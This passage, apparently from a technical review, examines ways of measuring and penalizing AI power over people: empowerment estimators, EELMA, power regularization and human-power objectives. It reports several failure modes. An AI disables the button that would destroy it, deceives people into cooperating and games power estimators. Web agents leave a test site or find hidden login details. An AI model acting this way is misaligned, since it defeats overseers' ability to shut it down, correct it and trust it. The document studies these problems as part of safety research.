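Measuring agents' joint power takes far more computation than measuring each agent's power separately. Two agents with five actions each have 25 combined actions per step, which gives about 95 trillion possible sequences over ten steps. The number of groups also grows quickly, and twenty agents can form 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, different groups.

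Little of the work of computing empowerment carries over from one state to the next. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, a 2026 paper that computes exact empowerment, points out that every state is a separate optimization problem. Attainable utility is easier in this respect, because a state's value follows from the values of neighboring states. But designers need a separate set of values for each agent and goal. With the 30 auxiliary goals that Turner and colleagues used, one agent requires 30 sets and 20 agents require 600. Each set also covers more states when there are more agents, because a state includes everyone's position. On a grid of 25 squares, one agent has 25 possible positions, three agents have 15,625 combinations, and 20 agents have about 9 × 10^27.

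Looking fewer steps ahead saves computation but misses any power that takes longer to use. Yang and colleagues looked only three steps ahead. Looking too far ahead can hide differences in power. In a 10 × 10 maze that Salge and colleagues describe, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits to 5.52, or from about 11 reachable squares to 46. Over 100 steps, an agent can reach every square from anywhere, so its empowerment is the same everywhere, and a penalty would not apply if the AI moved the agent from a dead end to the centre.

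### Channel capacity

When chance plays no part, empowerment only requires counting the distinct states an agent can reach. Otherwise the calculation uses channel capacity, a measure that engineers developed for noisy telephone and radio links. The agent's actions are the message and the later state is the signal that arrives. For a given way of choosing actions, the information that gets through is

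I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Channel capacity is the largest value of I over all ways of choosing actions. The mouse choosing between left and right has a capacity of 1 bit on dry ground, but 0.19 bits on ice, where it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time.

The standard way to find the maximum is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. For each sequence, it calculates d, the number of bits by which that sequence's outcomes differ from the average outcome. It then multiplies each probability by 2^d and rescales them to add up to 1. It recalculates d and updates the probabilities again until they barely change.

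Suppose an agent can go left, go right, or let a coin decide. All three options start with a probability of 1/3. Going left or right has a d of 1 and the coin has a d of 0, so after one round the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The estimate of empowerment, which is the average of d, rises from 0.67 bits to 0.8, then to 0.89, and approaches 1 as the coin's probability falls toward 0.

Each round of the algorithm has to process every action sequence and every outcome. The algorithm also assumes that designers already know how likely each outcome is for each sequence, an assumption that *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) makes explicit. Designers might know this for a robot in a simulator, but they would not for a person in a city.

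### What the approximations give up

The simplest shortcut is to sample action sequences at random and count the states they reach. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work that did this for 12 actions over 15 steps, which allow about 15 quadrillion sequences. The samples often missed places that an agent could reach only by a few exact moves, such as crossing a bridge. If an agent with five actions must start with six particular moves to cross, only one sequence in 15,625 will do it, and a random sample of 1,000 has about a 6% chance of including one. The 2018 method spends more of its samples on opening moves that have already led to new states. It needed fewer samples than random search to pick good actions, but a penalty also requires an accurate estimate of each agent's power. Where nothing happens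 by chance, sampling can underestimate power but not overestimate it, and the error is largest for agents whose power depends on a few precise steps, like a robot that must enter a code.

A variational bound avoids listing sequences by training a neural network, the decoder, to guess what an agent did from where it started and ended up. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, use the inequality

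I ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(A | S′, S)]

where q is the probability the decoder gives to the actions the agent actually took. If an agent chooses evenly among eight sequences, H(A) is 3 bits. A decoder that always identifies the right one gives an estimate of 3 bits, while one that always gives it a probability of 1/2 gives an estimate of 2. In small worlds, agents using this estimate behaved like agents using the exact calculation.

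The bound is never too high on average, but a penalty uses the difference between two estimates, and that difference can be too large or too small. Suppose an upgrade raises a robot's empowerment from 3 bits to 5. If the decoder was trained mostly on data from the old robot, the estimates might be 2.8 bits before and 3.1 after, so the penalty would be based on a gain of 0.3 bits instead of 2.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a contrastive estimate of a person's power. It trains networks to distinguish states that really followed from states taken from elsewhere in the data. One score takes the person's action into account and another does not, and the difference between them shows how much the action helps to predict what comes next. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, an assistant trained to raise this estimate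 scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random. This shows that the estimate is useful as a goal, at least with a simulated person, but not that it is accurate.

The estimate can also be off by a constant. The constant cancels out in a comparison of two states for one person, but it could distort a Gini index that compares people whose estimates come from different networks.

A more serious problem for an all-agent penalty is that the contrastive method measures effective empowerment, which depends on how an agent actually behaves, rather than channel capacity, which depends on what it could do. If a robot's program picks one definite action in every state, its effective empowerment is exactly zero, because its action in a given state never varies. Armstrong's hard-wired subagent would therefore have no measured power even right beside the red button, and the penalty would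 have the same gap it was meant to close.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) has the largest calculation for many agents at once, estimating empowerment for each of 125 simulated agents in a flock. The method treats an agent's actions as small nudges to what would happen if nobody acted, assumes that the effects are proportional to the nudges, and treats everyone else's actions as noise. Each agent in turn adjusts its range of actions to the noise from the others, until none can do better by changing. The computation in each round grows with the square of the number of agents, which is manageable even for thousands. But small nudges reveal little about abilities that either work completely or not at all. Almost any small change to a wrong password still leaves the account locked, so the method would tend to miss the power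 of someone who knows the right one.

### Who helps, and who plans well?

Even with better estimators, designers would have to make assumptions about how other people will behave. Suppose an AI opens a second corridor to someone's office, and a colleague can block only one corridor at a time. If the colleague would try to stop the person, their chance of reaching the office rises from 0 to 1. If the colleague would help or ignore them, it was already 1. A key to the two-key vault, by contrast, adds to someone's power only if the holder of the other key would help. An assumption that makes one of these acts look harmless can therefore make the other look like a large gain in power. Records of the colleague's past behaviour may not show which assumption is right, since people can respond differently once the AI has acted.

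Existing methods make this choice differently. Because Shah and colleagues count everyone else as noise, even a willing ally reduces an agent's measured power. For convenience, Yang and colleagues calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random. They suspect that their empowerment-maximizing assistant seldom froze the bystander because, under this assumption, doing so added little to the user's calculated empowerment.

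To predict what a person will try to do, Heitzig and Potham (2025) assume that the person expects the AI to take the worst action it has not ruled out, but they use the AI's actual policy to calculate whether the person will succeed. They say they make the pessimistic assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. A penalty based on the same assumption could wrongly count a binding promise as a large transfer of power.

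Designers must also decide how well to assume each person plans. Standard attainable utility assumes perfect planning and, in its simplest form, full knowledge of the state. A perfect planner at a locked account would type the right password at once, because those keystrokes are the best available actions. Telling a real person the password or teaching them chemistry would therefore leave their measured power unchanged, so an AI could avoid the penalty by giving people information instead of equipment. The tutor's lesson incurred a penalty only because the example assumed that the student could not already do what the lesson taught.

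A realistic model needs much more detail, so Heitzig and Potham include each person's habits, how often the person follows them, how reliably the person picks the better option when not following a habit, and what the person expects others to do. All of these can vary with the situation and the goal. Their learning method first works out how people would pursue each goal, then learns the AI's policy together with people's power. They are less sure that the second stage will settle on an answer, because the policy and people's power depend on each other. In their 2025 test, with one robot and one simulated person, the robot learned in all five runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way. For large populations, they suggest a single neural network that takes a description of the person and the goal as input. This would save a lot of computation, but it would probably be least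 accurate for people unlike those in its training data.

### Language-model agents

Attainable utility preservation was built for systems that learn a value for each action and auxiliary goal. A language-model agent, which uses a language model to do things like browse websites and run software, has no such list of values, though it may still hold some of the information internally. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in text-based grid worlds often represented the state and the value of actions more reliably than their behaviour suggested. An estimate based only on behaviour could therefore understate what such an agent could do with better prompting or training.

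*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduced EELMA, the first empowerment estimator for language model agents. EELMA collects transcripts of an agent's observations and actions, turns the text into lists of numbers that capture its meaning, and applies the contrastive method to them. It therefore also measures effective empowerment.

The researchers first tested EELMA on a small gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could calculate empowerment directly. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the calculated values, which is 1 when both put everything in the same order, was between 0.80 and 0.94. When the researchers reworded the gridworld's text, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, against 0.30 for a method that counted each wording as a new state. Agents told to reason before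 acting had higher measured empowerment (0.29 bits compared with 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi).

The researchers then used WebArena, a set of realistic browsing tasks on copies of websites. In three of its four domains, models with more measured empowerment tended to do better at the tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth domain, online shopping, showed no relationship. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39.

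Some of the failures would matter a great deal for a penalty. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, got a high power score on the Reddit tasks while doing badly at them, because in 40% of its runs it left the test site for the real internet. This gave it real control, but not over anything related to the task. In a test of customer service for a shop, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made many kinds of invalid request and got many kinds of error message back, though this was hardly control at all.

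In the experiment most relevant to a power penalty, GPT-4o used a shop's administration site with the automatic login removed. With a memory of one previous step, it found the username and password on a hidden page and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. EELMA's estimate averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. EELMA therefore identified a moment when an agent gained access, without prior information that logging in was important. But the true value can never be negative, so the −0.09 shows that the estimate's error was large compared with the effect.

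EELMA adds only about 5% to the cost of collecting the WebArena transcripts. But it learns from transcripts of past behavior, whereas a penalty requires predicting how an action would change an agent's power, possibly in situations no one has seen. Song and colleagues note that empowerment leaves out indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. The models they tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable agents may find ways of gaining control that these models did not. Yang and colleagues cite the work as an inspiration for measuring what bystanders lose, but their agents were simple planners in gridworlds, not language models.

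### Exploiting errors and watching people

An AI that optimizes against an estimated penalty will tend to pick plans whose penalty is underestimated. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans, each with a true penalty of 2. The estimates are right on average, but they have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest estimate will then be about 0.4. This underestimate grows as the AI compares more plans, and it occurs even if the AI doesn't understand the estimator.

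An AI that understands the estimator could exploit it deliberately. Effective empowerment falls when an agent acts more predictably, so the AI could equip a robot and keep its measured power low by programming it to follow a fixed routine until needed. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might game their measure. If the AI learns its own model of the world, errors in that model can also make its actions score better than they should. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and worry most about the parts of the model that describe human behaviour. For example, an AI that came to believe its operator was incompetent could hand over dangerous equipment with little penalty.

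Designers could train the estimator separately and keep it out of the AI's control, although this would not remove the selection effect. Heitzig and Potham have their AI favour better plans without always taking the best one, partly to limit damage from flaws in their measure. The AI is then less likely to choose the plan with the most extreme error, but it will sometimes choose a plan that is worse for the task.

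More accurate estimates of people's power would require watching them more closely. Myers and colleagues' assistant has to see what the person does, which they acknowledge may be difficult in practice. Song and colleagues warn that collecting transcripts in realistic settings raises privacy concerns, and recommend removing sensitive details. But the details people most want to keep private, such as passwords, debts, illnesses and whom they can rely on, often determine what they can do. Replacing these details with group averages would protect privacy but make the estimates less accurate for anyone unusual.

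Bystanders may never have agreed to have such records kept on them, and an all-agent penalty cannot leave them out. The records would also be useful to anyone who wanted to weaken the people in them. Myers and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of their objective produces an assistant that minimizes a person's empowerment, which someone could use against political opponents. An AI that collected such records on everyone it might affect would gain considerable power over those people, even if its only purpose was to calculate its penalty.

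## Is it better to penalize concentrated power than every change?

A penalty summed over every agent's change in power applies to an AI that teaches a class as well as to one that builds a robot. A penalty on concentrated power would not apply to most teaching. It would apply when ability becomes concentrated in a few agents, or when one agent could seriously harm others. The simplest version uses the Gini index, but it would not penalize an AI that weakens everyone equally. Researchers have developed two fuller methods. One measures how much each agent could hurt another, and the other rewards an AI for human power that is both large and evenly spread.

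### What one hostile move could cost

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a group of workers who can either make goods separately or form an assembly line. The line produces more, but any one worker can bring it to a halt. To measure this kind of exposure, they define the one-step adversarial power of agent j over agent i:

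power(i, j) = U_i(j acts as usual) − min over a of U_i(j takes action a once)

U_i is agent i's expected return from the present state onward. The second term is what i would get if j took the most harmful action available for one step and then went back to normal. Power in this sense depends only on the difference between j's options, so j has no power over i if every action available to j would reduce i's return by 10.

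Each agent then maximizes its return from the task minus λ times the power that others have over it, added up over all steps. A small game shows the effect. Two players each choose X, Y or Z at the same time. A player who chooses X gets 3, unless the other player attacks by choosing Z, in which case the player gets 0. A player who chooses Y gets 2 whatever the other does. If only reward matters, both players choose X. But the other player has a power of 3 over anyone who chooses X and none over anyone who chooses Y, so the penalized values are

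X: 3 − 3λ

Y: 2

The cautious option is better when λ is above 1/3. A larger version of the game has five options, ranging from one that gives a reward of 3 normally and −2 under attack to one that gives 1 either way. As λ rises, the best choice moves through them one at a time, at λ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.67 and 1, so designers can choose how much reward to give up for safety.

With more than two agents, the method needs a way to combine the power that different agents have over the same one. Li and Dennis used the average and left open which way is best. The average measures how exposed an agent is, but not whether the danger comes from a single agent. If one colleague could do 9 units of harm to an agent and two others could do none, the average is 3. It is also 3 if each of the three could do 3 units of harm, although only the first team has a single point of failure. Using the largest value instead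 would give 9 for the first team and 3 for the second.

The penalty also has to apply in every state, including those the agents would reach only if one of them misbehaved. The definition allows for only one hostile action, so if the penalty applied only at the start, further sabotage would count as impossible once a worker had sabotaged the line. The other workers would then have no reason to avoid forming another assembly line with the saboteur.

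### Two cooks and three pots

Li and Dennis tested two ways of training agents on this objective. The first, sample-based power regularization, replaces a teammate's action with a hostile one with probability λ at each step. The agent learns to limit the damage from hostile actions because it sometimes experiences them in training. The method is based on a proof that the penalized objective is equivalent to ordinary reward in a modified game where an adversary may take over a teammate for one step. The proof also shows that there is always a set of strategies in which no agent could improve its own balance of reward and power by changing only its own strategy.

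The second method, power regularization via intrinsic motivation, calculates the penalty directly. At each step, it compares how well the agent would do if the teammate acted normally with how well it would do if the teammate acted with hostility, and subtracts λ times the difference from the agent's reward. This gives a steadier training signal but requires a simulator that the designers can reset to the same state to try the other action. In both methods, a separate network learns which action would do the most harm, so there is no need to try every action.

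The main tests used a version of Overcooked with two simulated cooks, one of whom could reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. Each soup needed three of the same ingredient and earned a reward of 20. The cooks shared a pot in the middle of the kitchen, and each also had a private pot farther away. In the 105 steps available, they could make nine soups if one used the shared pot and the other a private one, or eight if both used private pots. The nine-soup plan put the cook using the shared pot at risk, because the other had to walk past it and could drop in the wrong ingredient, which nobody could then remove.

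In a second version, test tubes replaced the pots, and mixing the two ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. The researchers set λ to 0.25 in the ordinary kitchen and 0.0001 in the explosive one. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Kitchen | Training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
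| Ordinary | Random hostile actions | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Ordinary | Direct penalty | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive | Reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosive | Random hostile actions | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosive | Direct penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

The direct penalty reduced the reward by about 10% in both kitchens, roughly the difference between making nine soups and making eight. It also reduced power over each cook from more than 200 to about 80 in the ordinary kitchen, and from more than 100,000 to about 135 in the explosive one. The reward-only figures for the explosive kitchen vary a great deal between runs, partly because either cook could end up using the shared pot.

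Random hostile actions worked in the ordinary kitchen but did not reliably reduce power in the explosive one. At λ = 0.0001, a hostile action occurs about once every 95 episodes, so the cooks see too few to learn from. In three further runs, Li and Dennis replaced the trained adversary with one that always used whatever was in front of it, which could set off an explosion. Power fell to about 200, but reward also fell, to 65.5. The failure matters for safety because designers would most want the method for preventing rare disasters.

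Low power over an agent can mean that the agent has nothing to lose. One version of the direct method was so slow that its cooks had earned nothing by the end of training, so the power over each of them was 0. Like the Gini index, the power term alone would therefore improve if an AI made everyone worse off. The task reward corrects for this in a team that shares one reward, but an AI's task reward may not include the losses of the people around it.

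### Charging the AI instead of protecting it

In these experiments, each agent limits the power that others have over it. This would be dangerous if applied unchanged to an AI and its overseers. Suppose an AI expects a reward of 1 per step for 50 more steps, and a person can switch it off at any time. That person has a power of 50 over the AI, so the AI has a reason to put the switch out of reach. For safety, designers would instead have to penalize the AI for the power that it, or anything it builds, has over people.

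Reversed in this way, the measure has an advantage over effective empowerment because it considers every action an agent could take next, regardless of its programming. A hard-wired robot standing beside a hospital's main power switch has power over the patients even if it is programmed to walk past. A tutor's lesson incurs no penalty unless it gives the student a new way to hurt someone. An AI's measured power over people also grows as they come to depend on it, for example for electricity, even if its own equipment stays the same.

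But the measure considers only a single hostile action. A robot has no measured power if it needs two hostile moves in a row to do any damage and its usual program would undo the first. Nor do two robots that could do damage only by acting together, since the calculation changes one agent's action at a time. Li and Dennis list longer departures from normal behaviour as future work. Their proofs cover agents with conflicting goals, but all their training experiments in Overcooked used two cooks with the same reward. To protect people whose interests differ, designers would need to know each person's return U_i, and they can't reset a city to measure how much a hostile action would have reduced those returns.

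### A total that favours the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham measure what people could achieve across many possible goals, so they don't have to know what people want. The first of several layers in their measure is C, a person's ability to attain one goal. If the goal already holds, C is 1. Otherwise, C is its expected value at the next step multiplied by a discount factor, γ_h. With γ_h = 0.9, a goal that someone is certain to reach in three steps has a C of 0.729.

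The second layer combines a person's goals into their individual power, I_h, in bits:

I_h = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ

With their preferred setting of ζ = 2, reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has four goals with a C of 1/2. Each contributes 1/4, so the sum is 1 and the person has 0 bits. Someone who faces a lottery over k equally likely outcomes, with no influence on it, has −log₂ k bits, as far below zero as someone in full control of the outcomes is above it.

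The third layer combines everyone's individual power into a total:

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ·I_h)

Each person adds a term to the sum, and the term shrinks as their power grows, so a smaller sum means a higher P. Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of axioms, most of them adapted from welfare economics. P must rise whenever anyone gains power and nobody loses any. P must be anonymous, meaning it cannot favour particular people. Adding a person with unlimited power must leave P unchanged, which keeps the focus on people with little power. If every ability shrinks by the same factor, the ranking of situations must stay the same.

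Inequality aversion is the requirement that bears most directly on concentration. If power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, without reversing their order, P must rise. With ξ = 1, moving one bit from a person with 4 bits to a person with 2 raises P from 1.68 to 2, while the total stays at 6 bits.

Designers must choose ξ, which the axioms don't fix and which sets how strongly the total favours the least powerful. Suppose ξ is 2 and four people have 1 bit of power each. Each person adds 2^(−2), or 1/4, to the sum, so the sum is 1. If one person drops to 0 bits, that person's term alone becomes 1. The other three terms stay above 0 however much power those people gain, so the sum is always above 1 and P is always lower than before.

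With ξ = 1, the same sacrifice can raise P. The four terms start at 1/2 each, for a total of 2. If one person drops to 0 bits and the others rise to 3, the total falls to 1.375, so P rises. In general, gains to k other people who start at 1 bit can't outweigh that person's loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to a million others therefore takes a ξ of about 20, at which point the total depends almost entirely on the power of the people who have least. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has some minimal rights.

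The trade-offs are less extreme when people have well above the minimum amount of power. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham calculate that with ξ = 1, taking one option from a person who has many can be offset by giving two to someone with the same number, or five to someone with twice as many.

The last layer covers the future. If P_u is the value of P u steps from now, the AI's long-term objective is

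L = −log₂ E[(Σ_u γ_r^u · 2^(−η·P_u))^ρ]

Here γ_r is the AI's own discount factor and E is the average over the ways the future might go. The parameter η controls how strongly the objective favors evenness over time, as ξ does across people. With η = 1 and no discounting, the objective is higher if P is 2 at both of two steps than if it is 1 and then 3. A larger ρ makes the AI more averse to uncertainty about future power. In the 2025 experiment, the AI was 32 times as likely to choose an action if it was worth one more bit.

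That experiment, in which a robot fetched a key and unlocked a door for a simulated person, is the only test of the approach with a learning agent in either paper. The robot received no reward for these steps and did not know where the person wanted to go. It treated every open square as a possible goal, so unlocking the door raised the person's power because the person could then reach more squares. But with only one person, the sum for P had a single term, so the experiment could not test whether the robot would spread power evenly.

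### The five actions again

The earlier comparison of five actions gives a rough idea of what it would do. The AI starts with 4 bits, and its operator and a bystander start with 3 each. The table applies P, with ξ = 1, to the two people. For comparison, it also gives the sum of their bits, as in the equal-weight objective that Yang and colleagues tested, and the value of P with the AI included as a third agent.

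| What the AI does | P for the two people | Sum of their bits | P with the AI listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 6 | 1.68 |
| Takes resources for itself | 2 | 6 | 1.91 |
| Equips the operator | 2.68 | 8 | 2.19 |
| Publishes a tool for all | 3 | 8 | 2.42 |
| Moves ability from bystander to operator | 1.68 | 6 | 1.42 |
| Disables shared infrastructure | 1 | 4 | 0.42 |

P ranks the actions sensibly when they are judged by their effects on the two people. The public tool ranks best, taking from the bystander counts as a loss, and disabling the infrastructure ranks worst. A plain sum gives the public tool the same score as equipping the operator alone, and it scores taking from the bystander the same as doing nothing.

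The difference is larger when someone has almost no power. In one layout that Yang and colleagues examined, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could move the box but left it in place, because the user's goals never appeared in that corner. Suppose the user has 3 bits of power and the bystander has 0, so P is −0.17. Giving the user unlimited power would raise P only to 0, while freeing the bystander enough to have 1 bit would raise it to 0.68. A penalty on changes in power relative to inaction would give the assistant no reason to free the bystander, and would penalize it for doing so if the penalty also counted increases.

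But P stays at 2 when the AI takes resources for itself, because the formula counts only people. The AI can gather any amount of power without affecting its objective, as long as people keep theirs.

This objective rewards the AI for equipping the operator, a form of laundering that an own-power penalty doesn't penalize but doesn't reward either. The reward is limited, because P stays below 3 however powerful the operator becomes, as long as the bystander has 3 bits. But an AI that made the operator almost all-powerful would still score nearly as well as one that gave both people a useful tool.

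This calculation holds the bystander's power fixed, but in practice a very powerful operator might reduce it. Heitzig and Potham's measure would include that loss if the AI predicted it, since each person's chances of achieving their goals depend on what others are likely to do. They expect their AI to be reluctant to give people the means to harm themselves, and more reluctant to give them the means to harm others. In one worked example, the AI can give a person with about 100 attainable goals a pill that causes a permanent coma. It does so only if it estimates that the chance of the person taking the pill is below about one in a million per step. Because the measure relies on the AI's predictions, an AI that wrongly expects its operator to behave well will see little harm in making that operator dominant.

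### What such an AI would do

Heitzig and Potham work through several small cases to predict how an AI with this objective would behave, and some of the results are reassuring. The AI would promise in advance how it will respond to instructions, since knowing this helps people plan. It would also check before acting on an order that might be a mistake. In a case where a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the AI asks for confirmation once, according to the 2026 version of the calculation.

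When it divides resources between two people, the AI usually splits them equally. It may favour one person if power grows much faster than resources do. For example, if two people share one unit of resources and each person's power in bits is the square of their share, an equal split gives each person 0.25 bits and a P of −0.75. Giving everything to one person gives that person 1 bit and the other 0 bits, for a higher P of −0.58. The AI therefore concentrates the resources, even though the formula is averse to inequality.

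The AI might also deceive people. In another case, two people each choose whether to cooperate. In either stable outcome, one person cooperates and reaches their goal with probability 1/3, while the other defects and reaches theirs for certain. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4. Someone who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, so the AI can bring about the fairer outcome by making each person falsely believe that the other will defect. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and how they behave.

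The AI's own power can grow as a side effect of helping. In the 2025 supplement, an AI opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The AI hands over the readable switches at once because this raises human power. It keeps the rest because handing over switches people can't read would delay the next box. If each box holds ten switches and people can read four, after ten boxes people have 40 switches and the AI has 60. In the basic case, the AI doesn't use its switches because it doesn't know how people would want them set. But if it must flip the leftover switches to get the next box, it flips them.

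In the same example, suppose some switches could destroy the world and that these switches are more common in later boxes. The AI sometimes picks an inferior action, so it has to allow for the chance that it will flip one. At some point this risk outweighs the benefit of opening another box. An AI that makes more random choices reaches that point sooner, but it is also more likely to open the next box anyway.

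The objective can also lead the AI to stop people from destroying it. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working button gives a person more power because it adds options. But if pressing it would deprive the person of the AI's help, the AI also counts that loss. Because a pause is temporary and destruction is permanent, the AI usually leaves the pause button enabled and disables the destroy button.

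In the paper's numerical example, the person has the equivalent of 100 attainable goals while the AI is running, and the AI expects each button to be pressed with probability 1% per step. The AI then disables the destroy button no matter how many goals the person could attain without the AI. If the chance of the destroy button being pressed is only 0.1%, the AI leaves both buttons on as long as the person could still attain at least 92 goals without the AI, and disables both if the person could attain hardly any. The more people rely on the AI, the stronger its reason to resist them, and an objective that rewards power gained through the AI's help does little to discourage that reliance.

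### Adding the AI's own power

Adding the AI to the list makes the problem worse, because P rises with the power of everyone it covers. In the table, the AI's gain of 2 bits would raise P from 1.68 to 1.91. This would give the AI a direct incentive to gain power, which it didn't have before.

Designers would have to subtract the AI's power instead. Suppose they took P for the two people and deducted half a point for every bit of power the AI gained. Taking resources would then lower the score from 2 to 1, while publishing the tool would still raise it to 3. The deduction would have to cover other machines too, so building a robot with 3 bits of power would incur a deduction of 1.5 points. Designers would again need to find every machine the AI might use, though they wouldn't need to penalize every lesson. The deduction could also discourage the AI from acquiring equipment it needs to help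 people, and the score would still reward the AI for equipping a cooperative operator.

Another option is to use human power as a limit instead of a goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest letting an AI help its user in the ordinary way, but only through actions that are not expected to reduce total human power in the long run. This limit would forbid the last two actions in the table and allow the first three, judging by P alone. The AI would have less reason to run people's lives for the sake of their power, but it could still take resources for itself. And if a drought were about to reduce everyone's power whatever the AI did, the limit might forbid every action.

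They also propose a way to discourage dependence. The AI would plan as if, at every step, there were some chance that it would stop working or become corrupted and start trying to minimize human power. The first possibility gives it a reason to leave people able to manage without it. The second should make it treat the unused switches as a risk, since a corrupted AI could use them against people. This would account for the AI's own power without a separate deduction, but neither paper tests it, and the effect would depend on the probability of corruption the designers chose.

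Li and Dennis's measure could fill part of the same gap, because it tracks who could take people's power away. If a person can attain 100 goals with the AI's help and 10 without it, Heitzig and Potham's measure credits the AI with all 100. Applying one-step adversarial power to the person's attainable goals would add a penalty if the AI could withdraw that help in a single move. Designers could apply the same penalty when the AI gives its operator new power over a bystander. A tool that helps everyone grow food would then receive a small penalty, while one that lets anyone lock anyone else out of their bank account would receive a large one, even if the AI gave it to everybody.

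## Is it better to protect people only from losing power?

A loss-only penalty applies only when an agent's power falls below the baseline, so it doesn't penalize the AI for teaching people, curing them or publishing tools. The tutor that refused to teach once its class grew too large could teach a whole city at any value of λ, and its students could pass the lesson on. The AI would also have no reason to undo its help later (offsetting), because a person who keeps a new skill adds nothing to the penalty.

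### Credit that stops at the starting point

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, developed a loss-only formula for an AI that finishes its task before other agents use the same space. The AI doesn't know what those agents will want, so the designers give it a list of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). A value function gives the return someone can expect from each state. When the AI finishes, it receives a bonus on top of its task reward, proportional to

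Σ_V P(V) · min(V(s_end), V(s_0))

Here s_0 is the state in which the AI started and s_end is the state it leaves behind. Suppose a colleague could expect a return of 5 at the start, so V(s_0) is 5. If the AI leaves the colleague with 3, it gets credit for 3. If it leaves the colleague with 5 or 9, it gets credit for 5. Since V(s_0) is fixed, the bonus works like a constant reward minus a penalty for losses. A "caring coefficient" multiplies the bonus and plays the role of λ.

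Each value function can stand for a different person or a different goal that one person might have, so using many varied functions makes this close to a penalty on lost power. But if one function combines several people's returns, one person's gain can hide another's loss. Alamdari and colleagues also point out that an AI might do harm and then just enough good to offset it.

The other formulas reward help. One gives credit for all of V(s_end), averaged over the list. Another uses only the lowest V(s_end) on the list, and a variant protects whichever agent would be worst off. In one test, six agents took turns playing with a doll and lost 1 point for each step they walked. The first agent left the doll close to most of the others under the averaging formula. Under the lowest-value formula, it put the doll where the longest walk for any agent was as short as possible. It left the doll where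 it had found it under the loss-only formula, because moving it would have made one of the six worse off.

Rewarding an AI for helping one agent can hurt others. In another test, an AI that cared a lot about a garden's owner paid 50 to build a fence around the garden, which made a third agent walk farther. An AI that counted only losses of power would get no credit for making the garden safer than it was at the start, and the detour would count against it.

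Alamdari and colleagues' main early results come from Craft-World, a small grid in which two agents each had to make a box in a factory that had only one key. They tested only formulas that reward help, but the results suggest how much a loss-only AI would give up. In the version where both agents acted at once, the first agent's behaviour depended on its caring coefficient:

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent did | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
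|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returned the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Let the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key improved the total from −147 to −58, and waiting did not change it further. When the agents took turns instead, a very considerate first agent carried extra materials to the factory for the second, which lowered their average reward. An AI penalized only for reducing others' power should return the key, since the second agent could have used it at the start, but it would have no reason to wait or carry materials. Avoiding losses would therefore have secured most of the benefit in Craft-World, though this might not hold where people begin with very little.

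The conference version of the paper, by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), adds a shared-kitchen example that shows why the formula should use other people's abilities rather than the AI's own. After cooking with peanuts, an AI that imagined itself as the next cook spent one step cleaning, but the next cook had an allergy and still couldn't use the kitchen. An AI that used the next cook's own value function spent two steps disinfecting the kitchen.

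A further test measured abilities directly by counting how many of five agents could still reach the key to a mail room. With a caring coefficient of 1, the AI left the key where only two agents could reach it. Four could reach it when the coefficient was 5, and all five could only when it was raised to 25. Under a loss-only penalty, the AI will still accept someone's loss if avoiding it would reduce its reward by more than the penalty.

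*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents the same formulas as a way to respect people with different values. It suggests giving more weight to agents with lower expected returns, or letting the members of a group vote on a shared value function, but reports no new experiments. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to systems that plan with explicit symbolic rules, and defines harmful side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act.

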